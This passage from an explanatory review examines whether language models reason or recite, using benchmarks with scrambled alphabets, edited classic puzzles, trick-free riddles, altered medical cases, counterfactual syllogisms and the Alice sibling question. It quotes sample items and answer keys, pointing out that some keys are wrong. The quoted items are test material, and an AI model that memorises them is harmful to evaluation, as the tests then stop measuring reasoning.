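|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

GPT-5.4 has practically solved the test. Long and colleagues mention no code tool in their set-up, so the model presumably worked out the letters' positions in its written reasoning. Its success undermines any claim that language models in general can't do these puzzles. It doesn't show what GPT-3 and GPT-4 lacked, because a model could improve either by learning to count carefully in a chain of thought or by gaining a better grasp of analogy.

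GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when the interval grew from 1 to 2, even though the alphabet stayed the same. Trouble measuring distances along the alphabet would explain this. Qwen3.8-27B lost less than two points, so its errors must come mainly from something else. Many of the errors were again in puzzles that involve fixing a sequence. At the larger interval, Qwen scored 3% on these, GLM 7% and Kimi 48%. Without them, Qwen's average at that interval would be about 75% and Kimi's about 93%. Long and colleagues accepted only one answer per puzzle and didn't examine the errors, so some of these models may have followed a valid alternative rule, as GPT-4 often did in 2024.

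The ranking also depends on how much each model reasoned. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at the smaller interval, slightly below Kimi-K3. Long and colleagues didn't give the models equal amounts of computation, and they warn against attributing the differences in score to ability alone.

Every puzzle in the retest used the same scrambled alphabet, which Hodel and West published in 2023 along with code and puzzles, so recent models may have been trained on it. Using a second scrambled alphabet, as Webb and colleagues did, would have been an easy control. The retest also had no puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, so it can't measure how much scrambling changed the performance of any of the five models. GLM-5.3, for example, may be poor at letter-string puzzles whatever the order of the alphabet.

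The comparison with people is also loose. Long and colleagues tested no people themselves and took their human figure for the larger interval, 51.5%, from the earlier study by Webb and colleagues. Four of the five models beat it. The figure comes from 97 people who each attempted six puzzles in a paid online session of at most ten minutes. They found the larger interval much harder than other participants found the smaller one. By contrast, Hodel and West's students, who took part for course credit, were about as accurate on the same kind of puzzle as they were in the ordinary alphabet.

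## Famous problems with one condition changed

A puzzle in a scrambled alphabet is at least as hard as the ordinary version, so the added difficulty could always be part of the reason for a lower score. To rule that out, researchers change a famous problem so that its usual answer is wrong and, in most cases, the problem is easier. In one example, the river-crossing puzzle has a boat that holds everyone at once. A model that still gives the original solution either overlooked the change or noticed it and went back to the solution it knew.

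### Chameleons that can all turn maroon

For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each by hand to make its answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour.

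In the original puzzle, there are 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can't all end up the same colour. Each meeting takes one away from two of the counts and adds two to the other, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons ended up the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so those counts must have started a multiple of three apart, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and all 47 end up maroon.

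OpenAI's reasoning model o1 correctly answered "yes" to the edited puzzle, but it used a calculation suited to the original and didn't mention pairing. Human judges found leftovers from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 replies. In 22 of these, o1 gave almost exactly the original solution and got the answer wrong.

A model might also fail because the edited puzzle is less obvious than its writers think. To check, Malek and colleagues reworded 64 edited puzzles with short answers, keeping the logic but changing the setting. In one puzzle, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. The table shows accuracy on all 97 puzzles and on the 64.

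| Model | Original (97) | Edited (97) | Original (64) | Edited (64) | Edited and reworded (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models that took the reworded test scored 5 to 19 points higher on it than on the edited puzzles. Both versions use the same logic, so this difference is good evidence that resemblance to a famous puzzle causes errors. Resemblance doesn't explain all the errors, since o1 still missed 41% of the reworded puzzles.

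Some of the remaining errors may come from the marking. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 6 of the 97 original puzzles when people marked its answers, but it missed about 18 of the 64 that Malek and colleagues had chosen for marking by a program. If the program was too strict, it probably lowered the scores on all three versions of the 64, so the comparison between the edited and reworded versions should still hold.

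### When the edit looks like a mistake

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found larger falls in accuracy on 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese, most of them at primary-school level. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the edited version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 29.9% for o1 and from 86.5% to 22.7% for DeepSeek-R1. On the edited problems, these two reasoning models did about as well as GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model and scored 26.6%.

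In this test, 32 of the edited problems have no solution, and a model may assume that any question it receives has one. That assumption would explain only part of the fall in scores, because even if R1 had failed all 32, its score on the other 126 would be 28%.

The models may instead have taken the edits for typing errors and answered the question they thought the user meant to ask, which might be the most helpful response to a real user. To test this, Yan and colleagues assured the models in the prompt that the problem was correct and told them to follow its literal meaning. Accuracy on the edited problems rose from 29.9% to 41.0% for o1 but only from 22.7% to 26.3% for R1, so suspected typing errors explain at most a small part of the fall. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Models often became too strict about wording,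 for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

Wrong answers can help show whether a model answered the original problem instead of the changed one. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses maths problems so that they ask for a different quantity, and counts how often models still give the original answer. Models did this more often on older problem sets, such as MATH-500, than on newer ones, such as problems from a 2025 competition. This fits the idea that the models had memorised some of the older answers.

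The correct answer to one reversed problem was −1 foot. The model calculated this, rejected it because a number of feet can't be negative, and then gave 100 − 1 as 20, the answer to the original problem. A person might also have doubted an answer of −1 foot, but would have had no reason to arrive at 20.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a similar error with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. Several models still recommended switching in an edited version where the contestant should not switch.

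### Rabbits that can't breed

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) also examined the reasoning that models write before giving a wrong answer. Their test, ReasoningTrap, has 84 edited maths problems and 80 edited puzzles. Of the maths problems, 34 come from AIME, an American school competition, and 50 from MATH-500.

One of the puzzles is based on the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci numbers. The problem starts with one newborn pair of rabbits. Every pair takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair each month. The number of pairs in successive months is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. By the twelfth month there are 144 pairs.

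In the edited version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without long reasoning gave this answer. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, interpreted the infertility as temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci numbers.

In what Jang and colleagues call "interpretation overload", the model tries out several readings of a plain condition instead of using the obvious one. In "input distrust", the model treats the question as if it contains a typing or translation error. For example, one prompt specified that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but the model treated this as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In "partial instruction attention", the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable ones.

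Two measures quantify this behaviour. The contamination ratio is the share of a model's reasoning that is more similar to the original problem's solution than to the edited problem's. It does not measure contamination of the training data. To calculate the ratio, a program splits the reasoning into paragraphs and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for the two solutions, then checks which solution each paragraph is closer to.

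The other measure, p-pass@1, is the model's accuracy on replies that registered the changed condition.

```
contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution
                      ÷ all paragraphs

p-pass@1 = correct replies that registered the changed condition
           ÷ all replies that registered it
```

If a model gives 100 replies, recognizes the changed condition in 80 of them, and is correct in 40 of those 80, its p-pass@1 is 50%. The measure uses each reply to check whether the model understood the changed condition, and excludes replies in which the model misread or overlooked it.

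Accuracy by this measure hardly changed until the contamination ratio reached about 40%, and then it fell sharply. In wrong replies from reasoning models, the ratio also tended to rise as the reasoning went on. These results are better evidence of how replies go wrong than of why. A model that mentions the Fibonacci numbers only to reject them also raises its ratio, and a reply that ends with the original answer will naturally resemble the original solution.

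### Does longer reasoning make it worse?

Jang and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning. The first two rows of the table each compare a model with a separate reasoning model, and each of the other rows compares a single model with reasoning off and on. All figures are p-pass@1.

| Model | AIME, without | AIME, with | Puzzles, without | Puzzles, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 59.1% | 49.2% | 40.9% | 39.1% |
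| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 54.7% | 49.1% | 66.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.1% | 33.3% | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2% | 24.1% | 74.2% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6% | 50.5% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8% | 57.0% | 80.0% | 65.9% |

The 10-point AIME difference between Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, the reasoning model built on it, is weak evidence. The error margins are ±7.8 and ±6.8 points, about one standard error for 34 problems. If they are standard errors and the two scores are independent, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about −10 to 30 points. Over all replies, including those that missed the changed condition, the two models were only 3 points apart, at 45.8% and 42.5%.

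The way p-pass@1 selects replies may also favour models without long reasoning. GPT-4o-mini decides whether a reply reflects the condition by checking its first 15 paragraphs for steps that resemble the correct solution. Those paragraphs may include all of a short reply, even its final answer, so a wrong answer makes the reply more likely to be excluded. They include only the beginning of a long chain of thought, so more of a reasoning model's wrong answers may stay in its score.

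The puzzles provide clearer evidence for some models. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's accuracy over all replies fell from 67.7% to 37.2%, so the selection of replies can't explain the drop. But Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, so long reasoning doesn't always cause this kind of harm. The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas.

Jang and colleagues also made Qwen3-32B stop reasoning and answer after 2,000 tokens (word fragments). Its accuracy over all replies rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on the edited AIME problems but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the originals. The edited problems often need fewer steps, which explains why the limit did little harm, but not why it helped. By contrast, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high increased its accuracy on the edited MATH-500 problems from 26.5% to 38.5%.

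Mistakes in the answer key make the maths results harder to trust. GPT-4o-mini wrote the edited problems, o4-mini filtered them and a person reviewed them, but at least two of the six that Jang and colleagues print as samples have wrong answers. One asks for all real numbers x, other than 1, for which

```
(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2
```

The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. Another problem assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to the letters a to i, with a to f taking six consecutive numbers, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The key gives 1/36, but a smaller value is possible:

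```
(2×3×5 − 1×4×6) / (7×8×9) = 6/504 = 1/84
```

A third sample asks for the least possible value of a + b when b can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be closer to 1. A model that answered these three problems correctly would be marked wrong on all of them. If such marking errors are common in the full set, some of the apparent failures on the maths problems are correct answers.

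The puzzles' answers are mostly easier to check. In one, the solver must measure 3 gallons with several jugs, one of which holds exactly 3 gallons. An exception is a puzzle about the fewest inspections needed to find a scroll whose position is known. The answer key gives one inspection, although a solver could reasonably answer zero.

### Riddles without the trick

A newer study, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), includes a human comparison group. It uses 30 riddles from the internet, with a few words changed in each to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. How is this possible? The usual answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is the day after Sunday.

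Fascendini and colleagues gave all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each. They also had 100 adults each answer three real riddles and three edited ones. Sensible alternatives to the expected answers counted as correct. To test whether the models had memorised the real riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each one and asked them to complete it. The last column shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost exactly.

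| | Real riddles | Edited riddles | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

People were better at the edited riddles, while every model was better at the real ones. In 90.8% of errors on edited riddles, the model treated the question as a trick when a literal reading was enough.

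In the memorisation check, the better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the edited version. At 0.76 times the odds, a 50% chance of solving an edited riddle would fall to about 43%. Recall doesn't make failure inevitable, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but did far better on the edited ones.

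These scores don't show what the models can do when they have time to reason. Fascendini and colleagues report that no reply used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. GPT-5.4 got 43.3% of the edited riddles right, but it scored nearly perfectly on scrambled-alphabet puzzles at high effort. The researchers turned reasoning off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. Repeating the test with reasoning off and then on would show how much of the gap remains.

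The wording may also prompt a trick answer. In nine of the 30 edited riddles, the question is how something is possible, which people don't normally ask about a man who arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. It is reasonable to infer from the question that something needs explaining and look for a hidden meaning. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which features of the wording cause the errors. They could test the effect of this phrasing by asking "Which day did he leave?" or "Is anything odd about this?" instead.

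People who saw the same wording usually gave the literal answer, so the wording doesn't force readers to look for a trick. But each person saw a mixture of real and edited riddles, which may have made it clearer that some questions had no trick, whereas a model saw each question on its own. The researchers also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining people had no familiar answer to repeat, while the models often did. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles well and might give the old answer out of habit.

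A few of the expected answers are also debatable. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The edited version has four fish, and the expected answer is four people. But three people could also have one fish each, with one left over.

### Medical cases with the decisive evidence changed

Doctors sometimes face a similar problem when a patient has familiar symptoms but one detail rules out the usual diagnosis. Psychologists call the tendency to stick with a familiar solution when it no longer fits the Einstellung effect. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect in language models. One question describes a patient who has no brain but takes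 a blood thinner, which often suggests bleeding in the brain.

Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. Asked about measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb, o1 suggested using a special forehead cuff, which doesn't exist. The questions have no matched ordinary versions, so it is unclear how many errors came from the unusual detail rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

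*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 matched pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is a simulated patient from a public dataset. To create the second, a language model replaced the evidence that distinguishes the patient's disease from a competing one, so that the competing disease became the correct diagnosis, and left the rest of the description unchanged. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid.

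The main measure, the bias trap rate, is a default-answer rate limited to pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly. It is the share of those pairs in which the model repeats the original diagnosis for the edited case. The last column below shows how often the model found the new diagnosis in the same pairs.

| Model | Original case correct | Then repeats old diagnosis | Then finds new diagnosis |
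|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% |

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models learn common patterns so well that they become less able to detect evidence against them. The table gives only limited support for this. GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but found the new one about equally often. GPT-5's written reasoning gives some direct evidence, since it took no account of the key symptoms in more than 35% of the model's errors.

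The models diagnosed only about half of the original cases correctly, partly because the researchers kept only cases in which the dataset gave the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor almost equal probabilities, less than half a percentage point apart. A model that chose randomly between the two diseases would repeat the old diagnosis in half of the pairs without favoring it, so a trap rate near 50% is less alarming than it sounds. Random choice doesn't explain why GPT-5 chose the old diagnosis nearly twice as often as the new one. But most of the description still fits the old diagnosis, so a model may have given the new evidence too little weight rather than ignored it.

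It also isn't clear how well doctors would do, because the physicians checked the quality of the pairs rather than diagnosing the patients. If doctors who hadn't seen the original cases reliably found the new diagnosis, that would show the changed evidence was decisive, and the models' errors would be much stronger evidence that they were following a familiar pattern.

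## Logic with premises that are false in the real world

A doctor has to weigh new evidence against what usually happens. A logic problem demands something stricter, which is to accept the premises and set aside everything else. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, even if the premises are false in fact. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples of syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion:

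| Syllogism | Valid? | Conclusion true in fact? |
|---|---|---|
| All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | Yes | Yes |
| All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. | Yes | No |
| All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | No | Yes |
| All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. | No | No |

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is true. Someone who used only that test would accept the arguments about robins and roses and reject those about whales and mice. They would be right about robins and mice, so only arguments like the ones about whales and roses can reveal the bias.

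A model may do worse on base-9 sums because they take extra steps. Logic problems with false premises avoid this difficulty. Two arguments can have the same form and number of steps and differ only in whether the facts support the answer, so extra steps can't explain why a model does worse on one of them.

### The rewritten FOLIO problems

Wu and colleagues used FOLIO for the logic task in their 2023 study. FOLIO is a set of problems in ordinary English whose premises mostly agree with common sense. The model has to say whether a conclusion is necessarily true, necessarily false or neither. One researcher rewrote the premises of 81 problems by hand to contradict common sense, and another checked the result. In a made-up example, the premises are that all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, so the conclusion that all corgis are plants is necessarily true. The researchers instructed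 the model in the prompt not to use common sense or world knowledge.

GPT-4 answered 80 of the 81 original problems correctly (98.8%) and 67 of the 81 rewritten ones (82.7%) when it wrote out its steps. The other three models' scores fell by 15 to 23 points. GPT-4 also scored 97.4% on a comprehension check in which it was given an original premise and its rewritten version and had to identify which was definitely true.

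The way Wu and colleagues chose the 81 problems makes the gap harder to interpret. They took every problem whose premises GPT-4 classified as true and whose correct answer matched GPT-4's classification of the conclusion on its own. GPT-4 could therefore have solved all the original problems without using the premises. Its lower score on the rewritten problems may mean that these classifications led it to wrong answers, or only that they no longer helped. A third version with invented words would have separated these effects, because GPT-4 would have had no basis for classifying those conclusions without the premises.

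Wu and colleagues also looked for the bias in all 1,204 FOLIO problems as published. They asked each model to judge each premise and conclusion true, false or uncertain, then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how features of a problem change the odds of a right answer. These judgments would not affect the accuracy of a model that used only logic, but all four models were more often right when they had judged more of the premises true and when their judgment of the conclusion matched the right answer. They were more often wrong when they had judged more premises false or uncertain.

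The problems also differ in other ways, so the regression can't show that beliefs caused the errors. Many uncertain premises are about unknown people, such as whether someone called John can make popular meals, and those problems may simply be harder. The rewritten problems are better evidence of a cause, since their content was changed but their reasoning was meant to stay the same.

### People have the same bias

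Psychologists found belief bias in people long before anyone tested it in language models. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, illustrate it with two arguments:

```
All students read.                        All students read.
Some people who read also write essays.   Some people who read are professors.
So some students write essays.            So some students are professors.
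```

Both arguments are invalid, because the readers in the second premise may not include any students. People often accept the argument about essays but are much less likely to accept the one about professors. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

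Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to people and models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of PaLM 2. On syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when the right answer agreed with common beliefs. As in the 1983 study, the main error was accepting believable conclusions that didn't follow from the premises. The models also tended to make mistakes on the same syllogisms as people, even among problems of the same type.

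The bias depends on how hard the problem is. In an easier task, the prompt began "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and offered two endings, that seas are bigger than puddles or that seas are smaller. People and models nearly always chose the ending that logically followed, and the researchers found no significant effect of belief on accuracy.

### CounterLogic

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, built CounterLogic, a larger test with 1,800 problems. They began with ten sets of nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. From these they made true statements ("all cats are felines") and false ones ("some cats are not felines"), and put them into nine patterns of argument, such as "if p then q; p; so q". Half the arguments for each pattern are valid, and half agree with the facts. They then used GPT-4o to turn each argument into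 an ordinary passage and a question, so that models couldn't rely on recognising the logical notation.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model o3-mini, on CounterLogic and five existing sets of problems. The models, which wrote out their steps, averaged 72% accuracy when the facts agreed with the right answer and 58% when the facts conflicted with it. An earlier version of the paper, *If Pigs Could Fly… Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?* (2025), reported an average fall of 27%, about the size of the later version's gap on syllogisms alone. The table shows the 11 models' average scores from the later version. All the scores are for valid problems, where the right answer is to accept the conclusion.

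| Problems | Facts agree | Facts conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 95.7% | 68.5% |
| LogicBench (several kinds of logic) | 81.5% | 63.7% |
| FOLIO | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| KNOT, implicit (passages that contradict known facts) | 32.3% | 19.1% |
| CounterLogic | 75.6% | 71.3% |
| KNOT, explicit | 58.9% | 54.7% |

The overall gap on CounterLogic was only about 4 points, but it was over 30 points for two of the nine patterns, both of which involve negation (one is "p or q; not p; so q"). If the patterns count equally, the models must have done slightly better on problems that conflicted with real-world facts for some of the other seven. Longer chains of reasoning didn't widen the gap.

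LogicBench, FOLIO and KNOT don't record whether each conclusion agrees with the facts, so Joishy and colleagues asked the models themselves to judge this. The two columns therefore contain different problems, and those in one column may be harder for reasons unrelated to whether they agree with the facts. KNOT had about 15 problems that conflicted with the facts for every one that agreed.

The syllogisms have proper labels and the largest gap, but they seem to include no invalid arguments, because each model's overall score equals the average of its two scores on valid ones. A model that accepted every argument would score 100%, which may explain why the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.7% on conflicting syllogisms while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.9%. The test would also leave out invalid arguments with believable conclusions, the kind that misleads people most.

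Joishy and colleagues think models can do the logic but fail to set aside what they know. In their remedy, Flag & Reason, the model first judges whether the conclusion is factually correct, then receives the logic problem in a second prompt in the same conversation. This cut the average gap from 14 to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4%. GPT-4o's score on conflicting syllogisms rose from 76.1% to 99.8%. Putting both questions in a single prompt brought no improvement.

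Some of this gain probably came from models accepting conclusions more readily. On the valid half of CounterLogic, Flag & Reason raised the 11 models' average accuracy from 73.5% to 79.1%. Over the whole benchmark, the average rose only from 82.6% to 83.6%, so accuracy on the invalid half must have fallen from about 92% to 88%.

### Models with almost no bias

The two reasoning models in that study scored about the same on syllogisms whether or not the conclusions matched real-world facts. O3-mini scored 89.7% in both cases, and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.6% when the facts agreed and 97.6% when they didn't. But the set contained only valid arguments, so it can't show whether a model would also reject an invalid argument for a true conclusion.

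Poddar and colleagues included both kinds in their test of 14 models. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with nonsense in place of the content words, one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. Each model judged all 160 syllogisms in 12 settings, using four prompt styles at three levels of randomness. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict | Valid arguments accepted |
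|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 16.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The large gaps in the lower rows are poor evidence of belief bias. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so they put valid nonsense in the "conflict" group and invalid nonsense in the "agree" group. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agree" problems are invalid and 58 of the 78 "conflict" problems are valid. A model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% on the "agree" group and 26% on the "conflict" group, a 52-point gap unrelated to belief. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16.2% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many arguments, which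 explains why it scored higher on the "conflict" group.

The results at the top of the table don't have this problem, because those models were almost always right in both groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 accepted none of the invalid arguments in any of the 12 settings, even though 20 of those arguments had believable conclusions. Replacing the content words with nonsense changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdict less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that it judges short arguments by their form.

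*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) tested models in Japanese on valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions and found a similar difference between them. GPT-4o scored about 80%, Qwen3-32B about 99% and GPT-5-mini up to 99.7%. The paper attributes the difference to training in reasoning rather than model size. Because the syllogisms are valid, a model could again score well by accepting every conclusion, but the results of Poddar and colleagues make that an unlikely explanation for scores this high.

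Small models still had the bias in 2026. That year SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included a task on separating logic from content in several languages. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the part that asked only for a verdict on validity used 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of validity and belief. Its score rewarded both high accuracy and a small effect of belief. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 4B reasoned poorly and was strongly affected by belief. The model was more useful for translating each syllogism into formulas for a separate program that checks proofs. The paper also warns that the competition's score can penalize very accurate systems too heavily, because when a system makes only a few mistakes, it is largely a matter of chance whether they look like an effect of belief.

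Another entry, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), greatly reduced the effect by rewriting each argument in abstract form before judging it. In the scrambled-alphabet puzzles, replacing letters with numbers removed the change being tested. But in logic, the skill being tested is ignoring the content, so a model that replaces "pigs" with "A" and then reasons correctly has shown that skill. If a separate program does the reasoning, success shows only that the model can translate the argument into abstract form.

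### Is a bias that people share a failure of reasoning?

Lampinen and colleagues argue that a system can be sensitive to content and still be reasoning, since people are sensitive to content too. Their example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, but most people choose 3 instead of 7. In one earlier study, even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got less than half of such problems right, and nobody concludes from this that mathematicians can't reason. The larger models that Lampinen and colleagues tested generally did better than people on this task.

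The bias is also arguably sensible. An argument with true premises and a false conclusion can't be valid. Most of the premises people meet are true, so an absurd conclusion is usually a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people and models may both rely on content because it helps in familiar situations.

That defence doesn't apply when a model is told to assume the premises and ignore everything else. A false conclusion is then no evidence of a mistake, and a model that treats it as evidence isn't following the instructions. Since people show the same gap and plainly have some ability to reason logically, a gap is only weak evidence that a model has no such ability. But it still means that a score on believable arguments overstates how well the model, or the person, would do on unbelievable ones.

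The card task gives some evidence against Wu and colleagues' expectation that people would cope with unfamiliar conditions if they had enough time. Lampinen and colleagues separately analyzed the slowest 15% of their participants, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem. This group beat chance when the rule was realistic, such as a minimum drinking age, but stayed close to chance when it was arbitrary. Participants chose how long to spend, so the result doesn't show whether more time would have helped the others.

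On short syllogisms, the best recent models are more consistent than people, so a model can learn from text written by biased people without acquiring the same bias. It is therefore fair to expect a model to judge a simple argument by its form, even though many people don't.

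## Unfamiliar inputs under unchanged rules

Altered-rule tests use a model's score under the default rules to measure what it can do, but that score usually comes from familiar problems. The model may do badly on unfamiliar problems even when the rules stay the same. Researchers test for this by keeping the conditions w fixed and varying only the input x.

Suppose a model solves 95% of familiar problems under the default rules and 55% under an altered rule, a default-altered gap of 40 points. If it solves only 60% of unfamiliar problems under the default rules, up to 35 of those 40 points may come from unfamiliar inputs rather than the new rule. The 95% score would then overstate the model's skill with the default rules.

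### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) built their test around one short question. Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, and the number of brothers doesn't matter.

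The researchers wrote four versions of the problem, in which Alice has 6, 2, 4 or 1 sisters. They tested each model at least 30 times on every combination of version and prompt style. All four versions require the same single step, so a model that understands the problem should do about equally well on all four.

Most models averaged below 40%. GPT-4o averaged 58.9%, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%, but their accuracy varied greatly between versions of the problem. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost never when she had 1 brother and 4 sisters. If a benchmark included only one of these versions, GPT-4's score would depend almost entirely on which one it was. In an earlier version of the paper, *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024), the most common wrong answer was M, the number of Alice's sisters, which leaves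 out Alice herself.

Three easier questions about the same family served as controls: how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Most models got nearly all of these right in every version, including models that scored zero on the main question. They could therefore do the arithmetic and count Alice as a girl, but they didn't do so when the question was about her brother. Average scores rose when the prompt added that Alice is female, although "she" already implied it.

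The swings in score between versions may exaggerate the underlying weakness. Nezhurina and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks the word it rates most probable. A model that slightly favours the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in another can therefore score close to 100% on the first and close to 0% on the second. The researchers report that other settings gave the same main pattern, so the low temperature probably doesn't fully explain the swings.

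Four versions are also too few to show what makes a version hard. With the added sentence stating that Alice is female, GPT-4o was nearly always right when she had one or two sisters but right much less often when she had four or six. The number of sisters may matter, but the versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters are mentioned first. Asking each question 60 times gives a precise measure of accuracy on that question but little information about accuracy on others. The researchers list the lack of variety as a key limitation.

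### Reasoning models and leaked questions

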